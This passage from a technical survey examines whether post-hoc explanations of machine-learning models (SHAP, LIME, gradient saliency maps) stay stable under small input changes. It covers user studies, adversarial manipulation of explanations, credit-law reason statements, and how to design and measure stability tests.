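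Zhou and colleagues measured how often such generalisations fail. They used SHAP, a popular method that scores each word's contribution, on a model that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" scored 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. Words at least as positive as "memorable" scored at least 0.48 only 3.1% of the time, although a reader might conclude from this example that they would. To be right about 90% of the time, a rule for these words had to allow any score from −0.01 to 1, so a reader would learn almost nothing from it.

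Reading more explanations helped, though slowly. In one test, Zhou and colleagues took the scores of positive words from a random set of explanations, dropped the most extreme values, and checked how often the remaining range contained the scores of positive words in new sentences. On average, it did so 45% of the time with one explanation, 75% with ten, and 82% with thirty. Adding explanations also made the ranges wider and less informative.

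These figures compare different sentences, not near-copies, so they don't measure the harm that flips do. But they show how little a reader can safely conclude from a small sample, even when nobody has searched for unstable cases. An auditor who reads thirty randomly chosen explanations without finding an exception can be 95% confident only that exceptions make up less than about 10% of all cases. If explanations were stable, each one the auditor read would also apply to near-copies of its input, but the auditor would still need a large sample to learn about the rest.

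Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that some uses require explanations even more stable than the model. Their example is an image classifier that responds to both the object in the picture and background noise, where the noise that affects its output differs from image to image. A developer who wants to trace an output back to its inputs should see the noise. Someone who wants to understand the model and the phenomenon it models needs an explanation that focuses on what the model uses consistently across similar inputs and leaves out the noise, even though the model responds to it.

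This works as long as the omitted parts make little difference to the output. If background noise determines how the model labels an image, an explanation that omits it describes a better model than the one in use. Such an explanation would suit a scientist studying the objects in the images, but it could lead an auditor to approve a model that should fail.

### How people react when the cited concepts change

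Experiments have only partly answered whether flips mislead people in practice. In *Watch Out for Updates*, Wang and Yin (2023) ran three randomised experiments in which the features that an AI model cited changed while its predictions stayed the same. Each participant made 30 decisions with help from a model that showed its prediction and the two features that contributed most to it. After 15 decisions, the researchers told participants that the model was being updated. The updated model cited the same features as the old one would have for one group, about half new features for another, and almost all new features for the last. In one experiment, participants judged whether mushrooms were poisonous, a subject most people know little about. In the other two, they judged whether borrowers would default on loans. The researchers analysed data from 361, 394 and 412 people who passed the attention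 checks.

The changed explanations did not reliably affect how often people followed the model's predictions in any of the experiments. What people said about the model changed in the loan experiments, but the direction depended on whether the new features made sense to them. In one of these experiments, sensible features such as income replaced irrelevant ones such as the month of the loan, and satisfaction rose by 0.38 standard deviations in the group with the most change. In the other, irrelevant features replaced sensible ones and satisfaction fell by 0.39. Stated trust rose by 0.27 in the first and fell by 0.20 in the second, although these estimates were less certain. In the mushroom experiment, neither trust nor satisfaction changed reliably.

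Among the 98 mushroom participants who had correctly learned the old model's patterns, those who noticed more change in the explanations also tended to believe, without good reason, that the updated model was more accurate. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements. The results show that readers' satisfaction is a poor test of whether a flip is legitimate, because people may welcome a change for the worse if the new reasons sound plausible. They don't show that unannounced flips are harmless, because these participants knew the model had been updated, which gave them an innocent reason for the change. A reader who gets two different explanations from the same model on the same day has no such reason.

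Wang, Zhou and colleagues came closer to testing flips in *Impact of Fidelity and Robustness of Machine Learning Explanations on User Trust*. They recruited 30 people through their own social networks and asked them to predict students' performance from short profiles and explanations. The researchers made two small changes in succession to a student's profile, and the explanation either stayed nearly the same or fluctuated considerably. Participants reported the same level of trust in both conditions, but stable explanations did significantly better on a measure the researchers call behaviour-based trust (t = 3.84).

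That measure is the share of appropriate decisions, so the result suggests that people decided better with stable explanations, whether or not they trusted them more. This supports the auditor's complaint, but only for flips like those that come from the explanation method. The researchers simulated the fluctuations, so the unstable explanations didn't reflect any switch in the model. The experiment doesn't show how well people would decide with an explanation that changed because the model did.

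*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) suggests that readers already expect near-copies of a question to get the same answer, and that they need an explanation to identify the condition on which the answer depends. Participants predicted how a language model would answer a follow-up question, before and after reading its explanation of an earlier answer. When the follow-up was almost a paraphrase of the original question, many were right without the explanation because they assumed the model would answer the same way. When the follow-up changed an important condition, the explanation often dealt with something else and didn't help. For the loan applicants, the condition they need to know is the three-year threshold.

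### Stable explanations that hide a switch

Removing every flip would not solve the auditor's problem. Laugel and colleagues note that a method giving every input the same explanation would get a perfect stability score, no matter how wrong that explanation was.

Less extreme smoothing can also mislead. Suppose a method scores each feature by averaging over applicants whose accounts are up to half a year older or younger. For simplicity, assume that account ages are evenly spread and that the method gives full credit to either income or missed payments, whichever the tree uses for each applicant. For an account that is 2.99 years old, the average runs from 2.49 to 3.49 years. About 51% of that range lies below the threshold and 49% above it.

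| Account age | Income, exact | Missed payments, exact | Income, smoothed | Missed payments, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.99 years | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 3.01 years | 0 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The two applicants' smoothed scores differ by only 0.02, and an explanation that cites both features gives them identical lists. But each list includes a feature that the model didn't use for that applicant. The person with the slightly newer account might spend a year improving a payment record that didn't affect the decision. If the explanation cites only the top feature, it flips at three years despite the smoothing.

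The smoothed scores are a legitimate way to describe what the model tends to use for applicants whose accounts are about this old, but they mislead when a lender presents them as the reasons for one decision.

Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, require an explanation method to give similar explanations for similar cases and distinct explanations for distinct cases. A case is an input together with the model's output, so two nearly identical images count as distinct if the model labels them differently. If a method meets only the first requirement, it can hide a weakness in the model, such as a prediction that changes completely after an invisible change to the image. Meeting only the second can make the model seem more sensitive to trivial changes than it is. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions, since very different cases sometimes have the same explanation.

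Their definition, however, counts the two loan applicants as similar cases, because the inputs are almost the same and the outputs are identical, so it calls for similar explanations. Faithful explanations have to differ here, because the tree used income for one applicant and missed payments for the other. To catch a switch that leaves the output unchanged, a definition of similarity has to include what happens inside the model, as Agarwal and colleagues' comparison with internal representations does.

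### Explainers with interests of their own

The argument so far has assumed that whoever provides the explanation wants the reader to understand the model. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that this assumption fails in many of the situations where the law is supposed to require explanations. Developers debugging a model and scientists studying one share the goal of finding the best explanation. But an applicant who has been refused a loan may use the explanation to challenge the decision, and the bank would prefer one that is hard to challenge.

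The bank can usually find a favorable explanation without lying, because a complicated model has no single correct list of reasons. Bordt and colleagues applied four explanation methods to the same model's prediction for the same person, using a standard income dataset with twelve features. SHAP gave a large score to the first feature, whereas DiCE gave the largest score to the ninth. Whoever provides the explanation can also influence it through the method's settings, the exact shape of the model's decision boundary and, for some methods, the comparison group for the applicant.

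Choosing an explanation in this way can work because people react strongly to particular concepts. *How do I fool you?* (2019) reports a study in which 41 domain experts saw different explanations of a model that used race and gender, then said whether they would trust it enough to deploy it. Two explanations that left out race and gender led people to trust the model, while people who saw one that included them were unwilling to. Whether race and gender appeared mattered most, even though the researchers warned participants that the explanations were not causal. If an explanation lists only the top two concepts, a flip that moves gender from second to third place could therefore reverse an auditor's verdict, although the scores have hardly changed.

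If providers may blame every flip on a real boundary in the model, a dishonest one can excuse any inconsistency. If they must provide stable explanations, a dishonest one can choose a method that consistently cites harmless reasons. Applicants would struggle to notice either tactic because each usually sees only one explanation. Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners should often test the decisions directly instead of relying on explanations, for example by checking how the model treats applicants who differ in only one respect.

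US credit law shows how this works when a lender has to name a few reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, lenders must give rejected applicants a statement of reasons or tell them how to obtain one. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024), the statement must be specific, indicate the principal reasons, and "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The official commentary on the regulation adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. In practice, this creates a short list with a cutoff.

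The 2026 changes to Regulation B did not affect the duty to give reasons, which comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself. The final rule of 22 April, described on the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, removed liability for policies with discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, and a lawsuit in federal court seeks to overturn it, according to the National Consumer Law Center's article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*.

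The law requires accurate reasons but doesn't require that similar applicants receive similar ones. If a lender's system scores both account age and income, two nearly identical applicants can lawfully receive different fourth reasons. The commentary also lets lenders choose how to select the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, or with the average for all applicants.

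Suppose that an applicant scored 20 points for income and 15 for account age. The numbers are invented.

| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for account age | Applicant's shortfalls | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just qualified | 30 | 22 | 10 and 7 | Income |
| All applicants | 32 | 30 | 12 and 15 | Account age |

The model, the applicant and the applicant's points are the same in both rows, but the main reason differs. A lender that sticks to a comparison group chosen in advance cannot pick whichever reason suits it in each case. A rule against flips would not achieve this, because a lender could pick the more convenient group once and use it every time.

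### Debugging, generalising and contesting a decision

A developer who is debugging a model should accept any flip that comes from the model. The split at three years may be an accident of sparse training data, and an explanation that smoothed it away would hide the problem from the person who could fix it. As Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say, a broad definition of influence that includes noise is reasonable here. Flips at the method's cutoff are less of a problem for developers than for other readers, because a developer can see from the full list of scores that two were nearly tied.

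Someone who wants to generalise about a model needs to know where each explanation stops applying. A flip at a real switch in the model does no harm if the explanation also gives the condition for the switch, because that condition becomes part of the rule. For example, income counts for accounts under three years old, and missed payments count for older ones. A flip at the method's cutoff has no such condition, and these readers should not accept it because it makes the model appear to use different concepts when it does not. If the model switches too often in some area to describe, no rule holds there and the explanation has to make that clear. The extra stability that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recommend is useful to these readers if they also learn how much of the model's behaviour the explanation leaves out.

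A person who contests a decision needs the reasons that applied to that decision, even if the next applicant received different ones, so averaging over similar applicants is the wrong remedy for inconsistency. Still, Bove and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may take unstable explanations as proof that a system is unfair, and those people may sometimes be right. When two nearly identical applicants receive different reasons, either can fairly ask why. The applicant can check and dispute an answer like "Your account is less than three years old", but "Your fourth reason scored slightly higher than your fifth" is not a reason for the refusal.

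Near-ties also affect what a successful challenge can achieve. In the moderation example, sarcasm missed the original list by only 0.02. If the user persuades a reviewer that the comment contains no insult, sarcasm, which the explanation never mentioned, still counts against the comment almost as much as insult did.

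## Setting up a test of whether an explanation is stable

Sometimes an explanation cites different concepts because the model really did process the changed input differently, so a test of stability must also track what the model did. The tester must decide how to change the input, how to measure the change in the explanation and which controls to run, and each choice can affect the result. *Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (Huang, Mezzi and colleagues, 2024) cites image experiments in which testers could bias the result in whichever direction they wanted by choosing a particular combination of input change and distance measure. Testers should therefore write down their choices before they see any results.

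### Choosing how to change the input

Random noise is the simplest change to the input. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) randomly raises or lowers each pixel value in an image by a small fixed amount. Repeating this many times shows how often the explanation changes under ordinary disturbances, but it can easily miss rare changes.

Ghorbani and colleagues compare this noise with a worst-case search under the same limit per pixel. The search takes 300 small steps, each pushing the explanation further from the original. It then picks the image whose explanation differs most from the original among those that still get the original label. This shows how far someone could change the explanation by deliberately tampering with the input. If the search finds no flip, a better search still might, and only a proof such as the safe radius can rule out a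 flip.

For text, *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software catalogue of 68 changes, from typos and doubled spaces to paraphrases. Each change has one fixed definition, so "synonyms" means the same thing in any two studies that use the catalogue. A synonym swap changes only one word, so the tester can trace a flip to that word. A paraphrase shows whether the explanation depends on the wording when the meaning stays the same, but because it changes many words at once, the tester can't tell which edit caused a flip.

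When an explanation scores individual words, replacing "idiot" with "fool" in the input may change the cited word from "idiot" to "fool". The tester should not count that as a flip, and can either treat the two words as one concept or leave them out of the comparison. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, includes a measure that compares only the features that stayed the same.

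Another method in the catalogue uses the explanation to choose the change. The tester alters only the parts of the input that the explanation rates as unimportant, then explains the new input. If the cited concepts change, those parts mattered more than the explanation suggested, at least to the explanation method. DFKI describes a version for text in which the tester inserts a distracting phrase and counts how often the explanation cites the inserted words.

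Changing the input in small steps can show where an explanation starts citing different concepts. Huang, Mezzi and colleagues turn a circle into a triangle over 100 images and explain the classifier's output on each one. They expect the explanation to differ more from the first image's explanation as the classifier's confidence in "triangle" rises. If the explanation changes sharply between two consecutive images while the confidence hardly changes, the tester knows to examine that pair.

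### Checking that the meaning stayed the same

Two character edits turned "kiss" into "kill", and adding the single word "not" to "you are welcome here" changes its meaning just as much, from a greeting to a rejection. *Adversarial Gain* (2018) points out that a model can be entirely right to change its output when a phrase is negated. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) changes the meaning of Shakespeare's "summer's day" by replacing one word to make "winter's day". It also misspells "summer's" as "5umm3r's", which takes more character edits than many real changes of meaning but leaves the line readable.

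Tran compared edit distance with a second language model's judgement of whether the meaning had stayed the same. The rank correlation was −0.37, where −1 would mean that more edits always went with less preserved meaning. The tester therefore needs something besides edit distance to confirm that an edited text kept its meaning.

One way to check that a change to the input is small enough is to ask people whether it preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues recommend this question because people may call two sentences "similar" even when they differ by one crucial word. They suggest a scale from 1 to 5 and a minimum average of 4. Two published methods for fooling classifiers with synonyms averaged 3.28 and 2.70. One of them had turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues imposed stricter checks on meaning and grammar, the share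 of successful attacks fell from over 80% to under 20%. These attacks targeted labels, but a stability test that accepted the same swaps would count an explanation as unstable when it was right to change.

A second model is cheaper than a panel of people, but it needs testing too. Tran's judge rated the meaning as unchanged in an average of 67% of cases for changes meant to preserve it, and 15% for changes meant to alter the content. The 15% figure shows that it did not accept every change. However, it accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France", which looks like a different question. Tran used only six source texts, so testers should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions on their own data.

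Even a change that preserves meaning can matter to the task. Morris and colleagues give the example of replacing "why" with "wherefore". A model that sorts texts into modern and early modern English should be sensitive to this change, and its explanation should reflect it.

### Measuring the change in the explanation

For explanations made of scores, the tester can estimate the Lipschitz constant from a set of changed inputs x′₁, …, x′ₙ close to x:

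L̂(x) = max over i of ‖E(x′ᵢ) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ᵢ − x‖.

This is only a lower limit on the true constant. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, prefer maximum sensitivity, which leaves out the division:

S_max(x) = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x.

Many networks contain units with a kink in their response. Gradient scores jump at the kink, which makes their Lipschitz constant infinite. Maximum sensitivity, the largest change in the scores when the input moves by at most a distance r, stays finite as long as the scores have a limited range. It depends on r, so a result means little unless r is reported.

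In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) also divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input, but for text they replace edit distance with distance in meaning. They measure this distance with a sentence encoder, a network that gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. In one example, they replace the first word of "press the delete key" with either "hit" or "newspaper". "Hit" is much closer in meaning but changes the explanation's scores more, so the ratio is 30 for "hit" and 1.1 for "newspaper".

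Dividing by such small distances magnifies small errors in the encoder, which can then look like differences between explanation methods. The similarity for "hit" was about 0.98 out of 1, so the ratio's denominator was only about 0.02. Lowering the similarity from 0.9825 to 0.98 reduces the ratio from 30 to 26.

Flips concern lists, which need measures of their own. Top-k overlap is the share of the k cited concepts that stay on the list, and Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared concepts by the number that appear on either list:

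O(x, x′) = |C(x) ∩ C(x′)| / k

J(x, x′) = |C(x) ∩ C(x′)| / |C(x) ∪ C(x′)|

In the moderation example, the explanation cited threat and insult before the synonym swap, and threat and sarcasm after it. The lists share one of their two concepts, so the top-k overlap (O) is 1/2. They contain three distinct concepts between them, so the Jaccard overlap (J) is 1/3. When both lists have k concepts, J = O / (2 − O), so the two measures always rank results in the same order. Jaccard overlap is more useful when the lists differ in length, as the active sets of an SAE often do.

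Measures based on scores give a very different impression of the same flip:

| Measure | Moderation example | If nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the scores | 0.028 | 0 |
| Correlation between the scores | 0.996 | 1 |
| Correlation between the ranks | 0.8 | 1 |
| Top-k overlap | 1/2 | 1 |
| Jaccard overlap | 1/3 | 1 |

Testers also need to compare an overlap with chance. Two random lists of k concepts out of n share k/n of their concepts on average. The moderation model has only four candidate concepts, so an overlap of 1/2 between lists of two is no better than chance. For lists of fifty pixels out of 50,000, the chance level is 0.001, so an overlap of 1/2 would be far above it. Testers can include a method that assigns scores at random and see how much more stable the real explanations are.

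### Dividing by the change in the model

Agarwal and colleagues object that dividing by the change in the input assumes the model behaves alike on similar inputs. Their relative stability measures replace that denominator with a change in the model. The numerator is the proportional change in the explanation, with each score's change divided by its original value. For internal representations R(x), the measure is

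RRS(x) = max ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / max( ‖(R(x) − R(x′)) / R(x)‖, c ),

where the outer maximum covers nearby inputs with the same predicted label, and the small constant c prevents division by zero. The output version uses ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ in the denominator, where h(x) stands for the logits, the raw class scores that the model turns into probabilities. A third version uses the proportional change in the input. High values mean instability in all of them.

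In the moderation example, the score for insult fell by 4.8% and the score for sarcasm rose by 5%, a combined change of 6.9%. If the model's internal representation changed by 1%, the ratio is 6.9, so the explanation changed much more than the representation. If the representation changed by 70%, the ratio is about 0.1. To measure the change in which concepts are cited, a tester could use the Jaccard distance, 1 − J, as the numerator. The two ratios would then be about 67 and 0.95.

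These measures have limitations. A score that rises from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as a 100% change, though no reader would notice it. If the internal change is large, any change in the explanation is treated as acceptable, even a change to the wrong concepts. The representation version requires access to the model's internals. The output version doesn't, but it can't detect a switch like the one in the lender's tree, because the tree declines both applicants.

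### Averages and worst cases

All of the measures that take a maximum depend on the single worst input. As Subhash and colleagues note, a few isolated points can determine the result even if the explanation changes smoothly everywhere else. Average sensitivity uses all the sampled inputs:

S_avg(x) = (1/n) Σ ‖E(x′ᵢ) − E(x)‖.

For lists, the equivalent is the flip rate, the share of changed inputs whose explanations cite different concepts from the original. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of either quantity, but finding a maximum requires a search.

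Small samples miss rare flips. Suppose one in a thousand paraphrases flips an explanation. With 50 changed versions per input, the number Agarwal and colleagues used, a tester has only a 5% chance of seeing a flip. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 versions. *SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) estimates even smaller probabilities in stages. It measures how often random changes to the input push the explanation past an easy threshold, then starts from the changes that passed and measures how often further changes pass a harder one. If a tenth pass at each of five stages, the probability of passing all five is 1 in 100,000.

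A worst-case result depends on how thoroughly the tester searched. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per search for most methods but only 40 for two slow ones, including SHAP. A shorter search tends to find a smaller maximum, which makes a method look more stable than it is, so a fair comparison needs the same number of evaluations for each method.

An auditor who wants to know what ordinary users will experience needs the flip rate. If someone could gain by manipulating the explanation, the worst case matters more, because that person will search for it.

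Testers have to compare explanations input by input, because totals over a whole dataset can hide flips. In Tran's experiments, swapping easily confused words such as "their" and "there" changed about fifty answers but left each model's accuracy almost unchanged, because roughly as many answers became right as became wrong. Similarly, if "insult" replaces "sarcasm" in ten explanations and the reverse happens in ten others, the dataset's totals stay the same.

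### Rerunning the explanation on the same input

Some explanations change between runs even when the input stays the same. GPT-3.5's explanations cited age in 62% of runs on the nurse question, so the chance that only one of any two runs cites age is 2 × 0.62 × 0.38, or 47%. A tester can run the original question and a paraphrase a hundred times each, then compare how often the explanations of each version cite age. The two rates would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely cause.

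Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, use reruns to find out how far down a ranking the order is reliable. They run each method 50 times on the same input, which gives every feature a distribution of scores. The distance between two features' distributions p and q is a continuous version of Jaccard distance:

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q).

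The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features that are all at least a chosen distance from one another.

This is slightly weaker than what a list of citations needs. If k is 3, the order of the first three features is reliable, but the fourth overlaps with at least one of them, most likely the third, so a list of the top three may change from run to run. A list of the top two is safer because the third feature is clearly separated from both.

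Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a method's random choices, makes every rerun identical but doesn't make the explanation more reliable, because another seed could still produce a different list of concepts.

### Checking what the model did

If the flip rate is clearly above the rate for reruns, the tester has to find out whether the model also processed the changed input differently. Many measures require only that the predicted label stay the same, but a model can keep its label while its confidence rises from 51% to 99%. Some measures in the DFKI catalogue therefore require similar logits. Even similar logits may not be enough. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network to separate two classes and found slightly changed inputs that kept their label, although the network's internal representations of them had moved close to those of the other class.

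In *Evaluating Sensitivity Consistency of Explanations*, Tan checks whether the explanation and the model respond to the same things. The method hides random parts of an image thousands of times and records how much the model's confidence and the explanation change. The parts that most affect the confidence should also most affect the explanation. But the comparison uses only the model's output, so it would also miss a switch that leaves the output unchanged.

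A more direct check is to apply the explanation of one input to the other. Yeh and colleagues define infidelity as the average squared error when an explanation predicts how the output will respond to a change I:

INFD(E, x) = average of ( I·E(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )².

The first term is the predicted drop in the output, and the bracket contains the actual drop. To see whether the explanation of x also accounts for the model's behaviour at x′, the tester can keep E(x) but measure the actual drop at x′:

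average of ( I·E(x) − [f(x′) − f(x′ − I)] )².

Suppose each score in the moderation example is the amount by which the model's output falls when someone removes that concept. The first explanation predicts that removing the insult will lower the output by 0.42. If the actual drop in the changed comment is 0.40, the squared error is only 0.0004. The first explanation is still accurate for the changed comment, and the flip came from the cutoff.

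Suppose a higher income would reverse the decision for the loan applicant with the newer account. That applicant's explanation predicts a change of 1 when applied to the other applicant, but the actual change is 0 because the tree doesn't check the other applicant's income. The squared error is 1, which suggests that the tree really does use different concepts for the two applicants.

### Including a case with a known answer

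These checks can fail, so a test should include a model whose switch the tester already knows about. The lender's tree is a good example because anyone can read its three-year threshold. If the checks find no change in the model on either side of that threshold, they are not sensitive enough. If the explanation cites the same features on both sides, the explanation method has failed.

Testers rarely know which concepts a neural network relies on, but they can train one to rely on a concept they choose. Yeh and colleagues made images with a photo of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. In one training set, the photo always matched the caption, and the model learned to rely on the photo. In the other, they replaced 60% of the photos with ones from another class, and the model learned to rely on the caption. They confirmed this by hiding half of the image. The second model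 was 98% accurate with only the caption and 50% accurate with only the photo, which is no better than guessing.

A tester could combine these two models, using the first for images with a white border and the second for images with a black one. Changing the border from white to black would then switch the combined model from using the photo to using the caption, so a faithful explanation would have to change too.

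### Four possible outcomes

Each pair of inputs now falls into one of four groups. Here, "model changed" means that the model relied on different concepts for the two inputs, whether or not its output changed.

| | Explanation unchanged | Explanation changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | Stable, as it should be | Failure: the flip suggests a switch that did not happen |
| Model changed | Failure: the explanation hides a switch | Justified, if it cites the right new concepts |

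The moderation example belongs at the top right if the checks show that insult and sarcasm contributed about equally to both decisions. Someone who compares the two lists will then wrongly conclude that the synonym made the model treat an insult as sarcasm. An explanation that cites income for both loan applicants belongs at the bottom left.

Explanations in the other two groups can still be failures. GPT-3.5's explanations of its choice of nurse were stable about gender because they never mentioned it. An explanation can also change when there is a real switch and still cite the wrong concepts.

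Huang, Zhao and colleagues define both failures for image classifiers, but they use the model's label to decide whether the model changed. Under that rule, an accurate change in the explanation between the tree's two applicants would wrongly count as a failure, and so would correctly citing age for both the 17-year-old and the 18-year-old. They also treat explanations as consistent if their correlation is above 0.6, inconsistent if it is below 0.4, and undecided in between. The moderation explanation would count as consistent by that standard, since its correlation was 0.996.

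Testers should report two failure rates separately: how often the explanation changes when the model doesn't switch, and how often it stays the same when the model does. If the model switches in only one of every hundred pairs, an explanation that never changes is right for 99% of them but misses every switch. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones. A stability test can support that argument only if it includes enough pairs in which the model switched.

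For some pairs, the tester won't be able to tell whether the model changed. Laugel and colleagues discuss this problem for counterfactual explanations, which point to a nearby input that gets a different decision. These explanations are local by design, so two neighbouring inputs can correctly get different ones if they lie near different decision boundaries. A high Lipschitz estimate may then reflect the model's boundaries rather than the quality of the explanation method. Laugel and colleagues conclude that stability still lacks a proper definition.

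If a counterfactual explanation is supposed to give the nearest input with a different decision, a further check can show when the method has failed to find it. Suppose neighbouring inputs a and b get the same decision, and their explanations, E(a) and E(b), are different inputs that both get the other decision. If E(b) is closer to a than E(a) is, the method failed to find the nearest one for a. If E(a) is closer to a and E(b) is closer to b, the difference between the explanations may be real, although the method could have missed an even closer input.

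Other explanations can't be compared as simply, and a tester without access to the model's internals may not see an internal change. When the checks disagree or can't be run, the tester should record the pair as undecided and report the number of undecided pairs.

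## Testing saliency maps

A small change to an image can change which pixels a saliency map highlights, even when the classifier's label stays the same and its confidence barely moves. Experiments since 2017 have found many such cases, but fewer have established whether the model also began to process the image differently. Without knowing that, we can't tell whether the new map is wrong or correctly describes a fragile model.

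### How a gradient map jumps

Software computes a basic saliency map as follows.

1. The model processes the image and gives every class a score.
2. The software takes the score S of the predicted class, which is the highest.
3. It works backwards through the network, multiplying the slopes of successive layers, to find how fast S changes with each pixel value xⱼ.
4. It drops the signs, since a pixel can matter by raising or lowering the score. Ghorbani and colleagues also divide by the total, so that the scores add up to 1: Iⱼ = |∂S/∂xⱼ| / Σᵢ |∂S/∂xᵢ|.
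5. The explanation cites the k pixels with the highest scores.

Many image classifiers consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant, so its gradient stays the same. The units thus divide the space of possible images into what *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) calls linear regions. At the border between two regions, the network's output is continuous, because a unit's output is still zero when it switches on, but the gradient changes abruptly.

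A model with two pixels and one ReLU unit shows the effect:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 3 · ReLU(x₂ − 0.5).

| | Just below the border | Just above the border |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.8, 0.499) | (0.8, 0.501) |
| Output | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Map | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| Top pixel | First | Second |

When the second pixel brightened by 0.002, a unit inside the model switched on and the map's top pixel changed, although the output rose by only 0.003. The unit supplies less than half a percent of the output. The new map correctly shows how the model would respond to a slightly brighter pixel. If the second pixel brightens by another 0.2, the output rises by 0.6, as its gradient of 3 predicts. But the map misleads anyone who wants to know how much the pixel contributed to the present output. A reader who multiplies the pixel's gradient by its value will expect blacking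 it out to lower the output by 1.503, but the output falls by only 0.003.

Integrated Gradients, a common alternative, measures how much each pixel contributes to the output. It averages the gradient along a path from a reference image, often a black one, to the input, then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's change from the reference. With a black reference, the scores in this example go from (0.8, 0) to (0.8, 0.003), so they change no more than the output does, and the first pixel still has the highest score.

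*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) describes the derivatives of deep networks as inherently unstable, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls gradient-based scores intrinsically fragile. But the fragility depends on the model. A linear model has only one region, so its gradient is the same at every input.

### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

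Ghorbani and colleagues tested three methods on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, all of which a network called SqueezeNet classified correctly. The methods were the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference image. With each method, when they added random noise of 8 brightness levels per pixel, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000. Changes chosen to disturb the map had a much larger effect under the same limit per pixel. In one case, the focus of the map moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it. The labels stayed the same and the model's confidence did not change significantly. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to disturb.

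Random noise changes the maps less than an overlap near 30% suggests. A thousand pixels are about 2% of such an image, so that overlap is still roughly fifteen times chance. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, although small patches were sensitive to it. With tens of thousands of pixels to rank, many scores lie close to the cutoff, and noise can swap one pixel for its neighbour without moving the highlighted region. Such swaps do not explain the cloud, which a reader would take for a different reason.

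Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the maps were still correct. A gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one exact input, and it did so accurately both before and after the change. On this view, the two maps differ because the network is fragile. The argument is convincing for the plain gradient, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are supposed to divide the output among the input features, and an unchanged output doesn't obviously need a new division. A stable label and confidence can't establish whether the maps should have stayed the same.

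Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compared gradient methods with perturbation methods, which alter the input and measure the resulting outputs. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to those outputs. They used the local Lipschitz estimate to test seven methods on 100 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Minor changes to the input significantly changed the explanations from all seven methods, and LIME's changed the most. LIME scores whole patches of an image, so a small change can add or remove an entire patch. They also found two nearly indistinguishable photographs of a bull mastiff that had very different gradient maps, even though a ResNet classifier gave them probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307.

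Overall, the perturbation methods, LIME and SHAP, were less stable than the gradient methods, even though they received shorter searches, which tend to make a method look more stable. But LIME samples its altered inputs at random, so some of its instability might have appeared even if the image hadn't changed.

In a smaller test on an artificial dataset with two inputs, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a small neural network varied considerably between neighbouring points. A linear classifier weighs its inputs the same way everywhere, so the instability arose only with a model whose behaviour varies from point to point. The comparison can't show whether the explanations tracked that variation or exaggerated it. The same doubt applies to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's tests of LIME and SHAP on tables of ordinary data. Those tests used random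 forests, which combine many decision trees, and each tree can switch between features as abruptly as the lender's.

### Curvature

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a hardly visible change to an image can produce almost any map. They gave a picture of a dog the map of a picture of a cat, and made another map spell out that someone had manipulated it. They tested six methods on a network called VGG-16, with 100 ImageNet images for each method. Every image kept its label, and the list of class probabilities typically moved by only about 0.001. Results were comparable on three other networks. One of the six methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the output among the inputs. It changes smoothly on the toy model max(x₁, x₂), but that did not protect it from manipulation in a deep network.

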